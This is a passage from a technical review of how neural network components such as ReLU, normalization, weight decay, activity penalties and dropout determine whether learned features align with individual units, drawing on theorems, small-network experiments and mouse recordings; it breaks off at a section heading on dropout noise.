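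*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the penalty also encourages different outputs to share units. Suppose two outputs each need the same feature at strength 1. One unit with output weights (1, 1) has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate units with output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a total penalty of 2. A shared unit can still represent one clear feature that is useful for several outputs, but the penalty doesn't favor keeping a unit for only one purpose.

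A worked example from Whittington and Dorrell shows that the penalty doesn't always favour the fewest units either. Their network has to sort four inputs, at the corners of a square, into two classes. Each class contains two opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the classes. A third coordinate identifies the class, with the value Δ for one and −Δ for the other.

A network can solve this with two units that read the third coordinate, each active for a whole class, with a weight-decay penalty of 4/Δ. It can also use four units, each active for a single input, with a penalty of 8/√(2 + Δ²). At Δ = 1, the two-unit solution has the lower penalty (4 versus 4.62). At Δ = 0.5, the four-unit solution does (5.33 versus 8), because reading such a small coordinate takes large weights. The switch comes at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82. So a penalty that is neutral between axes in a linear network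 can determine what individual ReLU units respond to.

The derivation is exact only for activation functions, such as ReLU, that allow free rescaling. GELU behaves like ReLU for inputs far from zero but differs near zero, so the per-unit penalty is an approximation for GELU networks.

### The symmetries together

The table lists the changes to the activations that each component allows. A layer allows a change if the neighbouring weights can compensate for it, and a penalty allows a change if its value stays the same.

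| Component | Changes it allows | Does it treat the unit axes as special? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible matrix | No |
| ReLU | Reordering units, multiplying each by a positive number | Yes |
| GELU | Reordering units | Yes |
| RMSNorm without gains | Rotations | No |
| Learned gains | Rotations, once the next matrix absorbs the gains | Not in the finished network, but possibly during training |
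| Mean subtraction in LayerNorm | Rotations that keep (1, 1, …, 1) in place | No, it singles out an equal mixture of all units |
| BatchNorm during training | Reordering and rescaling units | Yes, but it puts no cost on activity |
| L1 penalty on activations | Reordering units, flipping signs | Yes, usually favouring few units |
| L2 penalty on activations | Rotations | No |
| Penalty on the largest activation | Reordering units, flipping signs | Yes, favouring many units |
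| Weight decay in a linear network | Rotations | No |
| Weight decay with ReLU | Reordering units | Yes, through a charge of ‖w‖‖v‖ per unit |

A network has rotational symmetry at a given point only if every component that acts there preserves it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and rounding to a coarse grid of numbers can both break the symmetry.

### Special axes without aligned features

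A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features align with individual units, even without superposition. For example, the L1 and fourth-power penalties have the same symmetries, reordering units and flipping signs. But for a feature vector of fixed length, the L1 penalty is lowest when the feature lies on a single unit, while the fourth-power penalty is lowest when it is spread over as many units as possible.

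ReLU restricts which spread-out codes can pass through intact, but it doesn't require one unit per feature. It leaves (½, ½, ½, ½) unchanged, just as it leaves (1, 0, 0, 0) unchanged, so a positive feature can pass through while spread over four units. However, it changes (½, ½, −½, −½) to (½, ½, 0, 0).

The function a network computes may not determine the activity of its hidden units. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with more hidden units than their function requires. Such a network can contain duplicate units, or groups of units whose effects on the output cancel. As a result, two networks can compute exactly the same function while differing almost completely in which inputs produce similar hidden activity. Choosing the network with the smallest weights can remove this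 ambiguity under certain conditions, so a penalty on weight size may affect hidden activity even when it doesn't change the function.

Godfrey and colleagues measured how much of the difference between trained networks ReLU's symmetries explain. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points, each about 91% accurate, and used a linear layer to connect the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. If both networks had given the same features their own units, a connecting layer that only reordered and rescaled units would have been enough. Combined networks with this restricted layer lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers tested, while those with an unrestricted linear layer lost almost none. Order and scale therefore explain much of the difference between two networks, but the remaining gap suggests that some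 features are spread over several units, in combinations that vary between networks.

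## Adding an energy cost by hand: theorems and small-network experiments

Ordinary training doesn't directly penalize a network for the size of its activations, but researchers can add such a penalty to the loss and see how it affects what the units represent. A sum-of-squares penalty doesn't change when the activations are rotated, so it should align features with individual units only if something else breaks that symmetry, such as a rule that activations can't fall below zero.

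### The nonnegativity theorem

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that this combination works for a simple code. The code must represent several independent factors, which are properties of the input that vary separately, such as an animal's location and an object's position. Each factor has mean zero and variance σ², and ranges from −a to a. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant baseline.

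The theorem requires that no neuron's activity be negative and that the variances of all the neurons' activities add up to a fixed number C. Without the second constraint, a code with no activity at all would use the least energy. If a code satisfies both constraints and has the lowest possible average sum of squared activity, each of its neurons represents at most one factor.

The proof turns on the baseline. Because the factors are independent, they will sometimes all take the values that push a given neuron lowest. If neuron j gives factor k the weight Mⱼₖ, it needs a baseline of a Σₖ|Mⱼₖ| to stay at zero or above in that worst case. Adding the squared baselines to the variances gives

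energy = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ Σₗ≠ₖ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no neuron gives weight to two different factors.

Suppose two factors are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that each has a variance of 1/3. If each factor has its own neuron, both neurons need a baseline of 1, and the energy is 2 × (1/3 + 1²) = 2.67. Now suppose one neuron carries 0.8 of the first factor minus 0.6 of the second, and the other carries 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. This is a rotation, so the variances stay the same, but each neuron now needs a baseline of 1.4. The larger baselines raise the energy by 1.92, to 2 × (1/3 + 1.4²) = 4.59.

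The theorem limits how many factors each neuron represents, but any number of neurons can represent the same factor. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weights, produce the same output as the original for the same energy. A sum-of-squares cost can therefore make every neuron represent a single factor and still spread each factor over many neurons.

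### The corrected second theorem

A layer inside a network rarely receives the factors one by one. It receives a mixture, x = De, where e is the list of factors and D is a matrix that blends them. The second theorem of Whittington and colleagues covers this case, but the published version contained an error, which Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted. In the corrected version, the least-energy code still has at most one factor per neuron, and it represents every factor, provided that:

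- the columns of D are at right angles and equally long
- the activity is a linear function of the factors plus a baseline, and never negative
- a later layer can recover x exactly, using read-out weights whose squares add up to a fixed number.

The published version required only that the sum of the squared read-out weights be finite. Under that condition there is no least-energy code, because a network can always halve its activity and double its read-out weights. The published version also didn't state that the activity must be linear in the factors, without which the theorem is false.

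The counterexample in the corrigendum uses no baselines. Whittington and colleagues rotate the same two factors by 45 degrees to get two signals, u and v, each of which mixes both factors. They then give each signal two neurons, one active when the signal is positive and the other when it is negative, like the pairs neuroscientists call ON and OFF cells. No activity is negative, a later layer recovers u by subtracting one of its neurons from the other, and every neuron responds to both factors. This code's energy is 0.67, compared with 1.33 for the best linear code with the same sum of squared read-out weights. Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code with those read-out weights can use less energy.

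The squared activities of an ON and OFF pair add up to the square of the signal, so the total doesn't depend on how the factors were rotated before the split. An aligned set of pairs also uses 0.67. The table compares four codes for the two factors, all with squared read-out weights that add up to 4. (The linear codes use half as much energy as in the earlier example because they have larger read-out weights.)

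| Code | Sum of squared activity | Sum of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, with baselines | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Turned 45 degrees, with baselines | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Aligned, ON and OFF pairs | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Turned 45 degrees, ON and OFF pairs | 0.67 | 0.94 |

When a layer can split its signals into pairs, as a ReLU layer can, a sum-of-squares penalty no longer favours alignment. A penalty proportional to activity, which is closer to the energy that spikes use, then slightly favours mixing. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about ReLU networks, and Whittington and colleagues now describe their evidence for nonlinear codes as empirical.

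How much this matters depends on how often a feature is absent. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out the least-energy nonnegative code for a single variable I that is zero or positive. It uses ON and OFF neurons when I is usually present, but only ON neurons when

probability that I = 0 > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²)

If I is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whenever it is present, this means it is absent more than 43% of the time. Dorrell and colleagues use the result to explain why the retina's dense code splits variables into ON and OFF channels while sparser codes in the cortex don't.

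Rare features also give the network a reason, once again, to align features with individual neurons. An aligned code needs only two neurons to represent two features, x and y, that are never negative. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, one of its signals becomes x − y, which can be negative and so needs two neurons, one for each sign. The rotated code has the same sum of squared activity, but it uses three neurons and its sum of squared read-out weights is 50% larger.

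### Networks trained with the penalty

To test the idea in trained networks, Whittington and colleagues added penalties on squared activity, squared weights, and negative activity to the usual loss. They sometimes replaced the penalty on negative activity with a ReLU. The weight penalty stops the network from shrinking its activity and enlarging its weights to compensate.

Their first network had one hidden layer of 188 units. Its input was a rotated mixture of six independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it had to output six other linear mixtures of them. With all three penalties, the hidden units divided into groups that each carried one factor. When the researchers removed any one penalty, the units mixed factors.

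An ordinary ReLU network trained with weight decay has two of these three ingredients but no penalty on activity. In this experiment, those two did not separate the factors without the activity penalty. This is fairly direct evidence that an activity cost can help an artificial network separate factors when standard training doesn't, though only for a small network with a very tidy task.

In a deeper network, with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures, but when Whittington and colleagues cubed each input, only the later layers did. The early layers have to undo the cubing, so their activity can't be linear in the factors. The last hidden layer feeds the output through a single matrix, which is the situation the theorem describes. If this pattern holds in larger networks, an activity penalty would do least to separate factors in the layers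 whose computation is most nonlinear.

Whittington and colleagues found the same result in autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. They mixed six factors into 50 numbers and trained autoencoders with ten units in the compressed layer. The units separated the factors only when all the penalties were applied, both for linear mixtures and for mixtures that had passed through a small random ReLU network.

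For a harder test they used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes that vary in six factors, including the object's shape and colour. They trained a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its compressed units and has a loss that already limits their activity. With a ReLU and a weight penalty added, its units matched the six factors better than those of almost any version of β-VAE, a standard method for producing such matches, and it still reconstructed the images well. Adding a ReLU to β-VAE improved its scores too. These results are harder to credit to an energy cost, because the noise acts on each unit separately and may favour particular axes on its own.

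Whittington and colleagues also tried to reproduce two kinds of neuron found in rodents. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations, and object-vector cells fire at a certain distance and direction from an object. The researchers trained a model to predict its location, the presence of objects and the best next move in small simulated worlds. When object positions varied between worlds, a model with ReLU units developed separate populations resembling the two kinds of cell. Without the ReLU, all the units looked alike, each with several irregular patches of activity. When every world had its objects in the same places, location and object position were no longer independent, and the units' responses to location shifted to follow the objects.

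### Why a sparsity penalty can fail

Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparsity could explain these results, since a ReLU also makes many activations zero. They trained the one-hidden-layer network with an L1 penalty on the activations, at a range of strengths, and the units didn't separate the factors. An L1 penalty on the weights didn't separate them either.

This fits the earlier comparison of two evenly spread features, in which turning the code lowered the L1 penalty by 6% when activity could be negative. Points with the same L1 penalty form a diamond with corners on the axes. The square that the two factors fill fits inside the smallest such diamond when the square is turned by 45 degrees, which makes the code as mixed as possible.

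This result seems to contradict a well-known finding in computational neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reconstruct patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns. They penalized the model for using many patterns at once, for example with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the patterns' coefficients. The model learned small oriented edges, much like those that individual neurons respond to in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. This approach is called sparse coding.

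The two results differ mainly in their inputs. Any particular edge is absent from most patches of a photograph, whereas a factor spread evenly over its range is almost never near zero. In the two-feature example, the L1 penalty begins to favour the aligned code once each feature is absent about 12% of the time, and any particular edge is absent far more often than that. This is probably why sparse coding finds edges, though Dorrell and colleagues note that nobody has worked out the exact conditions under which it produces such edge detectors.

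An experiment with categories supports this explanation. Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder on six categories, only one of which could be present at a time. Here the L1 penalty did make each unit represent a single category, as did their own combination of penalties. They also proved that if the categories are equally likely, activity is nonnegative, and the sum of squared read-out weights is fixed, each neuron in the least-energy code represents at most one category.

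Attwell and Laughlin got the opposite answer for the same kind of problem. In their most energy-efficient code for 100 conditions, two of 15 neurons fired. The results differ because Attwell and Laughlin count the energy a neuron uses at rest, so each extra neuron adds to the total, while the category theorem assumes a silent neuron uses none. A dense layer is closer to Attwell and Laughlin's case, because every extra unit adds operations. The effect of an L1 penalty, which some developers use to silence units in a language model and save time, should therefore depend on how rare the model's features are and whether it has enough units for them.

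### Which combinations of factors occur

The theorem assumed that the factors are independent, which is a stronger assumption than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that the least-energy code depends mostly on which extreme combinations of the factors ever occur.

Suppose a neuron adds two uncorrelated factors that each range from −1 to 1. If both can be −1 at once, the neuron needs a baseline of 2, which adds 4 to its average squared activity. Two separate neurons would need a baseline of 1 each, which adds only 2 in total. But if the factors never reach their lowest values together and their lowest sum is −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1.2, which adds 1.44, less than the separate neurons' total. The two arrangements add the same amount when the lowest sum is −√2,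 or about −1.41.

For two such factors, the full condition can be pictured by plotting every input as a point, with one factor on each axis, and stretching a rubber band around all the points. The least-energy linear code separates the factors if the band encloses a circle of radius 1, and otherwise mixes them. Correlations between the factors turn the circle into an ellipse. The condition is exact for a linear autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs perfectly, and it does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty.

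Because only the outermost points matter, a single input can change which code is best. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset on which the best code separated two factors, removed one point near a corner, and found that the best code now mixed them. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When they let the autoencoder make small errors, it ignored very rare points.

Independent features that are usually absent satisfy the condition easily. It is enough that each feature can take its lowest value both when the other is at its lowest and when the other is at its highest, and a rare feature is often absent whatever values the others take. Two features are more likely to share units if they are strongly linked, so that one never occurs without the other.

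Nonlinear networks followed the same trend. In one test, a ReLU network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units specialized in one answer or the other. Dorrell and colleagues then removed some combinations of region and position from the training data. Removing combinations from the corners made the units increasingly mix the two variables, but removing the whole diagonal did not.

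The condition also accounts for two experiments on rats that seemed to conflict. In one, grid cells shifted their firing towards places where the animals found rewards, and in the other they kept a purely spatial pattern. In the first, the possible reward locations stayed fixed for a whole day, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the second, the animals also spent periods searching for randomly placed food, so every combination was possible, though some were much more common. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on mixtures of rooms with fixed rewards and rooms with random rewards. The networks kept position and reward in separate units unless every room had fixed rewards.

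In 2026, Dorrell and colleagues extended the exact condition to inputs that are any linear mixture of the factors. If two factors affect the inputs similarly, the weight penalty favors similar representations of them, which can change which factors units mix and which they separate. They also showed that when neurons' responses differ enough from one another, any rotation of the code other than a reordering of the neurons would make some activity negative, so every least-energy code contains the same set of neurons.

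*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) reports that when the inputs are symmetrical, an L1 penalty and nonnegativity may not be enough to select a single pattern of similarities between responses, let alone a single set of neurons.

### Other effects of an energy cost

Penalizing activity can change how a network represents its inputs without giving each unit its own feature. Grytskyy and Jolivet (2021), in *A learning rule balancing energy consumption and information maximization*, trained three output neurons to convey which of 16 inputs was present, with a penalty for every spike. When the penalty was high enough, common inputs caused little or no firing and rare ones tended to activate all three neurons. Morse code likewise gives common letters short signals. With so few neurons, the network saved energy by assigning combinations with few spikes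 to common inputs, and each neuron responded to many inputs.

A hard limit on how often a neuron fires can make it more selective, but again not necessarily for one kind of situation. Balduzzi, Ortega and Besserve (2012), in *Metabolic cost as an organizing principle for cooperative learning*, studied model neurons that earn rewards only when they spike and may spike only a certain fraction of the time. The best strategy is to spike in the situations with the highest rewards. With a limit of 15%, a neuron in their example earned an average of 0.89 per spike, while spiking in the remaining situations would have averaged 0.21. A tighter limit makes each spike more informative, because fewer situations cause it. Those situations all have high rewards, but they may otherwise be unrelated.

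An energy cost can also lead units in a recurrent network to take on different roles. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) trained such networks to use little energy while receiving predictable inputs. Some units came to predict the input and inhibit the expected part of it, which reduces activity and so saves energy, while others signalled the remaining errors.

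Zhang, Chitic and Bohté found similar behaviour in a network of spiking neurons (*Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, 2025). Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann gave a recurrent network a series of glimpses of an image, along with signals about each coming eye movement (*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, 2025). They penalized the total input to each unit before its activation function. The network learned to predict and inhibit the content of the next glimpse, which it did by converting eye positions into positions within the image. These experiments show that an energy penalty can strongly affect what units do, but a unit that signals prediction errors may still respond to many unrelated features.

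### Tests in mice

If energy costs helped determine the axes of the brain's code, a rotated version of that code should use more energy. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) tested this in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, using published recordings from mouse primary visual cortex, including one of about 20,000 neurons. They rotated the neurons' responses at random, then raised each rotated neuron's baseline just enough to keep its activity from going negative. Rotation preserves the similarity between any two responses, so in their model a later neuron could learn equally well from the original code and any rotated one.

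The real code had much lower total activity than the random rotations, whether the mice saw striped patterns or natural images. Its neurons were also more selective. The result held for electrical recordings from a separate dataset, which matters because the main recordings measured calcium, an indirect sign of spikes.

This fits the energy explanation, but it also fits others. A random rotation blends every neuron with all the others, so almost any code whose neurons are usually quiet would probably use less activity than its rotations, whatever had made the neurons quiet. Bordelon and Pehlevan also searched for better rotations, starting from the mouse's real code, and found one with even lower activity. They also caution that real neurons are noisy. With some kinds of noise, raising a neuron's baseline loses information, so the rotated codes might not be equally useful in a brain.

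Another approach is to reduce the energy supply and see whether neurons become more selective. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, fed male mice less until they weighed 85% of their original weight, then recorded from the same part of the cortex. The neurons became less selective, responding to a range of orientations 32% broader than in well-fed mice, and the animals were worse at telling similar patterns apart.

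The neurons had saved energy without firing less. The currents they received through excitatory synapses were 29% smaller, which reduced the ATP needed to pump the ions back out by the same proportion. They still fired at the usual rate because their voltage was closer to the level at which they spike and they reacted more strongly to each unit of current. These changes also made their responses more variable, so they sometimes fired for orientations that would normally have left them silent. Giving the mice leptin, a hormone that signals the body's fat reserves, restored the sharper tuning.

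These findings contradict the simple prediction that less energy means more selective neurons, but they are weak evidence against the theorem. The theorem compares codes that convey the same information, whereas the hungry mice's codes lost some precision. The change also took place over two to three weeks in adult animals, whose neurons had acquired their preferred orientations long before. It may not occur in all mice, since *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, indicates that males and females respond differently.

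## Nonlinearities: experiments that change or rotate the activation function

In Whittington and colleagues' small network, weight decay and nonnegative activity didn't give each factor its own units unless training also penalized activity. An elementwise activation function might still have some effect by itself. ReLU doesn't penalize activity, since it passes an activation of 100 unchanged, just as it does one of 0.1. But it does treat the units' axes differently from other directions, and symmetry alone doesn't determine whether training then concentrates features on single units or spreads them over many. Several researchers have therefore changed the activation function and examined how the activations changed.

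### Rotating the function's axes

In an ordinary network, the optimizer, the normalization layers and the activation function may all favour the same axes, so finding features on those axes doesn't reveal the cause. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, isolated the activation function by rotating it. An ordinary tanh layer applies tanh to each coordinate of a vector x. Bird's version chooses other perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, applies tanh to the component of x along each of them, and adds up the results:

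f(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ

If the b's are the unit axes, this is the ordinary activation function. Otherwise, the function's special directions generally mix several units.

Bird trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR), mostly with 10 or 24 units in the compressed layer. Training used plain gradient descent with momentum, initial weights drawn from a bell curve, and no normalization or weight penalty, so that little besides the activation function could favour particular directions. The smaller models had no activation function before the compressed layer. The tanh acted only on that layer's output, so it could affect that layer's activations only through training.

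To detect alignment, Bird rotates a direction through the plane defined by two of the function's axes. At each position, the method records the share of activation vectors that lie within a fixed angle of that direction, about 26 degrees in the main tests. If the vectors gather around the axes, the share peaks every 90 degrees, when the direction lies along an axis. If they gather around the diagonals, it peaks halfway between the axes.

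In a digit autoencoder with 24 compressed units, the share was very low before training. After training, it peaked at the function's axes, reaching about 90% of the test images in some planes but staying close to zero in many others. Bird repeated the test on a 10-unit network with three sets of axes: the function's, the units' own, and a random set. Only the function's axes produced regular peaks. This is good evidence that an activation function can make activations align with particular axes, and that the units' own axes had no special status independent of the function in these networks.

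The activations didn't always move towards the axes. Bird also built functions with more or fewer special directions than an ordinary tanh has. With 25 evenly spaced directions in a 24-unit layer, the activations in small autoencoders gathered between the special directions, while larger autoencoders showed the opposite. Even with ordinary perpendicular axes, activations in a few planes of the larger networks gathered around the diagonals. Bird suggests that using the diagonals may increase capacity. A layer of 10 units has 20 directions along its axes, counting positive and negative separately, but 1,024 diagonals on which every unit's activation is equally far from zero. The diagonals are closer together, however, so the signals on them interfere more.

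Alignment across a whole dataset also doesn't show that an axis represents one recognisable thing. When Bird sorted the photographs by category, activations along one axis were negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and deer, among others. Bird interprets this axis as detecting the presence or absence of sky and water. Several other axes responded in nearly the same way, so the network had duplicated this feature across several axes. These examples were hand-picked and their labels are subjective, and some axes showed no such differences between categories.

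### Removing the special axes

A second set of experiments used an activation function with no special axes at all. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that applies tanh to the vector's length and leaves its direction alone:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

Both functions turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). But ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76), while the rotation-symmetric version gives (0.63, 0.63). ("Quantised" in the title means that activations cluster around a few directions. It has nothing to do with storing numbers in few bits.)

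Bird trained five CIFAR autoencoders of each kind, with 18 compressed units, for up to 125 epochs. In the ordinary tanh networks, the activations gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals, while in the rotation-symmetric networks they stayed spread out in all directions. Bird counted how often an activation vector had more than three quarters of its length in a plane defined by two axes. The count was about 2,000 before training and stayed there in the rotation-symmetric networks, but rose to around 200,000 in the ordinary ones.

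The hundredfold increase is less dramatic than it sounds because, with 18 units, a vector on one axis is counted 17 times, once for each plane containing that axis. The 200,000 could therefore come from as few as 12,000 images, less than a quarter of the training set, although Bird takes it to mean that the great majority of activations had aligned. Bird also relies mainly on inspecting density plots, without a statistical test, and the plotting method can produce faint clusters on the axes even from random data. However, the beams in the ordinary networks are much stronger than those clusters and appear only during training.

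The two tanh versions differ in output size as well as symmetry. Ordinary tanh can output a vector as long as √18, or about 4.2, while the rotation-symmetric version never exceeds a length of 1. Bird also repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU, whose output has no upper limit and which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. The ordinary version again produced beams and the rotation-symmetric version didn't, although its activations clustered somewhat.

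The ordinary networks' activations gathered more tightly around the axes as Bird widened the layer from 18 units to 24 and then 32. In some networks with 12 units, the activations tended to lie away from the axes instead, with fewer vectors near the planes than in the rotation-symmetric networks. Bird suspects that a very narrow layer needs the extra capacity of the diagonals.

With a rotation-symmetric activation function, what counts as a single unit also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses this to simplify a weight matrix W. Any such matrix can be written as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and Λ is zero except on its diagonal. Rotating the input to the activation functions before and after W rotates their output in the same way, so the neighbouring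 layers can absorb Q and R. This leaves Λ, which connects each unit to just one unit in the next layer. For a layer of 1,000 units, replacing W with Λ reduces a million weights to a thousand without changing the function the network computes. Treating every second layer this way removes nearly half the parameters of a deep, wide network.

In such a network, an engineer can decide after training which directions to call units. Bird proposes choosing directions that are easier to interpret, using a method for finding statistically independent signals. A ReLU network's symmetries don't allow this choice.

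### How firmly an activation function fixes the axes

Godfrey and colleagues' classification gives every leaky ReLU the same symmetry group, whether it multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 or is almost linear and multiplies them by 0.9. The two seem unlikely to affect training in the same way. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) measured the difference in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, but they studied how layers relate to one another, not what single units represent.

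Jeong and colleagues' main network classified handwritten digits using 16 layers of 256 units. Each layer added its output to a running sum, as in a transformer's residual stream. For every layer, they found the input direction that the weight matrix amplifies most, then measured how closely it matched the next layer's most amplified direction. They call the average match "continuity", which is 1 if the directions are identical and about 0.05 if they are random.

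| Activation function | Nonlinear? | Treats axes as special? | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 0.26 |
| Fixed scaling of each coordinate | No | Yes | 0.16 |
| Rotation-symmetric (sets every length to 1) | Yes | No | 0.44 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.9 | Slightly | Yes | 0.27 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.53 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 0.91 |
| Tanh | Yes | Yes | 0.85 |
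| ReLU | Yes | Yes | 0.96 |

Continuity was high only when the activation function was nonlinear and treated the axes as special. Among the nonlinear functions, continuity was generally higher the more the result depended on whether the researchers rotated a vector before or after applying the function. So a function's symmetry group determines whether the axes are special, but not how strongly the function aligns the network with them. LayerNorm also affected continuity, raising it to 0.67 when added to the network that had no activation function.

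The linear network scores so low because nothing keeps its layers in a common set of axes. Neighbouring layers can compensate for any invertible change of axes between them, so the loss is flat in those directions. The gradient never points along them, but Adam scales each weight's step separately, which moves the network along them anyway. In one run that started from very small weights, this motion made up between 38% and 86% of each update's size, and continuity rose to 0.96 and then fell to 0.16. When Jeong and colleagues removed the motion at every step, continuity stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the same period, though it later declined slowly.

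They also rotated the activations between the layers of trained networks and adjusted the neighbouring weights to compensate. In the linear network, accuracy stayed at 91.5% however far they rotated the activations. In the ReLU network, the weights can't fully compensate, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 96.3% with rotations of up to half a radian (29 degrees), to 50% with one radian, and to chance with two. Some of this loss comes from the connections that carry the running sum past each layer. The adjusted weights have to rotate that sum too, and in a ReLU network the correction passes through the ReLU.

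These results show that ReLU stops the network from drifting freely between rotated versions of itself, which is necessary for features to stay aligned with units. They don't show that ReLU gives features their own units, because a direction can match from layer to layer and still mix all 256 units.

Jeong and colleagues found a similar effect in a small transformer with 34 million parameters and eight layers. The vectors that attention heads average, known as values, should have no special axes according to the symmetry argument, and the output directions of the matrices that produce them had a continuity of only 0.04. This rose to 0.47 when the researchers applied an elementwise function to the values, with no measurable loss in the model's ability to predict text. Removing the activation function from the feed-forward layers lowered the continuity of the matrix that feeds it from 0.66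 to 0.37. But those layers still had special axes, because they multiplied two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

### Why features still share units

When a network uses superposition, representing more features than it has units, some features must share units, even if the activation function strongly favours aligning each feature with a single unit. Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 with toy models, very small networks trained to compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it. Each feature was usually absent, and when present took a random value between 0 and 1. Some features counted for more in the loss than others.

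The simplest case has two features, x and y, and one hidden unit. The network can store x − y in that unit, then reconstruct x as ReLU(x − y) and y as ReLU(y − x). If only x is present, both reconstructions are correct, because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Errors occur only when both features are present. If the two features matter equally and each is present 10% of the time, the average squared error is about 0.003. Devoting the unit to one feature and always guessing the average for the other gives an error of about 0.031. Sharing the unit gives a lower error as long as each feature is present less than 57% of the time.

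Overlapping feature directions in this way works better in larger layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. The overlap causes interference, but rare features seldom occur together, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features, it represented only the two most important ones if the features were always present. It represented four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

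Those hidden dimensions had no activation function, so they had no special axes. Elhage and colleagues then put a ReLU on the hidden layer, using five units and ten features. When each feature was present at least half the time, every unit represented a single feature, so at least half of the features were not represented. When features were present between 20% and 50% of the time, three units still represented one feature each, and the other two together represented three more. Below about 8%, every unit helped represent several features. Below about 4%, each feature was represented by a different pair of units, which used all ten possible pairs.

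That last arrangement resembles the two-out-of-15 code that Attwell and Laughlin calculated for the brain. Here the shortage of units was enough to produce it, without any penalty on activity during training. The ReLU aligned the code with the units, in that each feature used a small, definite set of them, but rare features still shared units.

Elhage and colleagues showed only the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting in this experiment. The hidden ReLU made reconstruction harder, and the trained network bypassed it whenever possible. If the units had adjustable biases, for example, training made the biases positive, which kept the units in the range where ReLU returns its input unchanged. The researchers therefore trained other networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which the ReLU helps compute because it equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With six units for three features,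 each feature got two units of its own, one for positive values and one for negative.

Later results suggest that the arrangement of overlapping features depends partly on the activation function. In Bird's CIFAR autoencoders, tanh networks tended to place their clusters at right angles first, while leaky ReLU networks placed them in opposite pairs from the start on the same task. Some of the geometry in the toy models may therefore come from the choice of ReLU, not only from the trade-off between capacity and interference.

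### From small networks to large ones

Using small networks let Bird remove almost every other influence on the axes and change only the activation function. But that simplicity makes it hard to say how much the function matters in a large model, which usually has normalization layers and an optimizer such as Adam that may also favour particular axes. Bird notes that nobody yet knows which of these influences is strongest. There is also little basis for extrapolating to layers with thousands of units, because activations in the ordinary tanh networks avoided the axes at 12 units but gathered around them at 32.

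Observations of larger networks fit a combination of the two effects. Elhage and colleagues report that many units in the early layers of an image classifier each respond to one recognisable feature, but that such units seem to be rare in large language models. Both kinds of network use elementwise activation functions, so the function alone can't explain the difference. Language may involve many more rare features per unit, and features in the toy models shared units most under that condition. Testing this would mean training language models with rotated or rotation-symmetric activation functions and examining what their units respond to. Jeong and colleagues came closest with their transformer, but they measured only how its weight matrices matched between layers.

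## Dropout and per-unit noise: derivations and experiments

Random noise during training can both make the unit axes special and determine whether features align with them. An activation function can do the first without the second. The best-known kind of noise is dropout, which switches off a random selection of units each time the network processes an example. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) explains that this is meant to stop the network from depending too much on particular units. Dropout resembles an energy cost in that large activations raise the loss. But for a single feature, it has the opposite effect from the energy cost of spikes, because the loss is lowest when many units share the feature.

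### The noise that dropout adds

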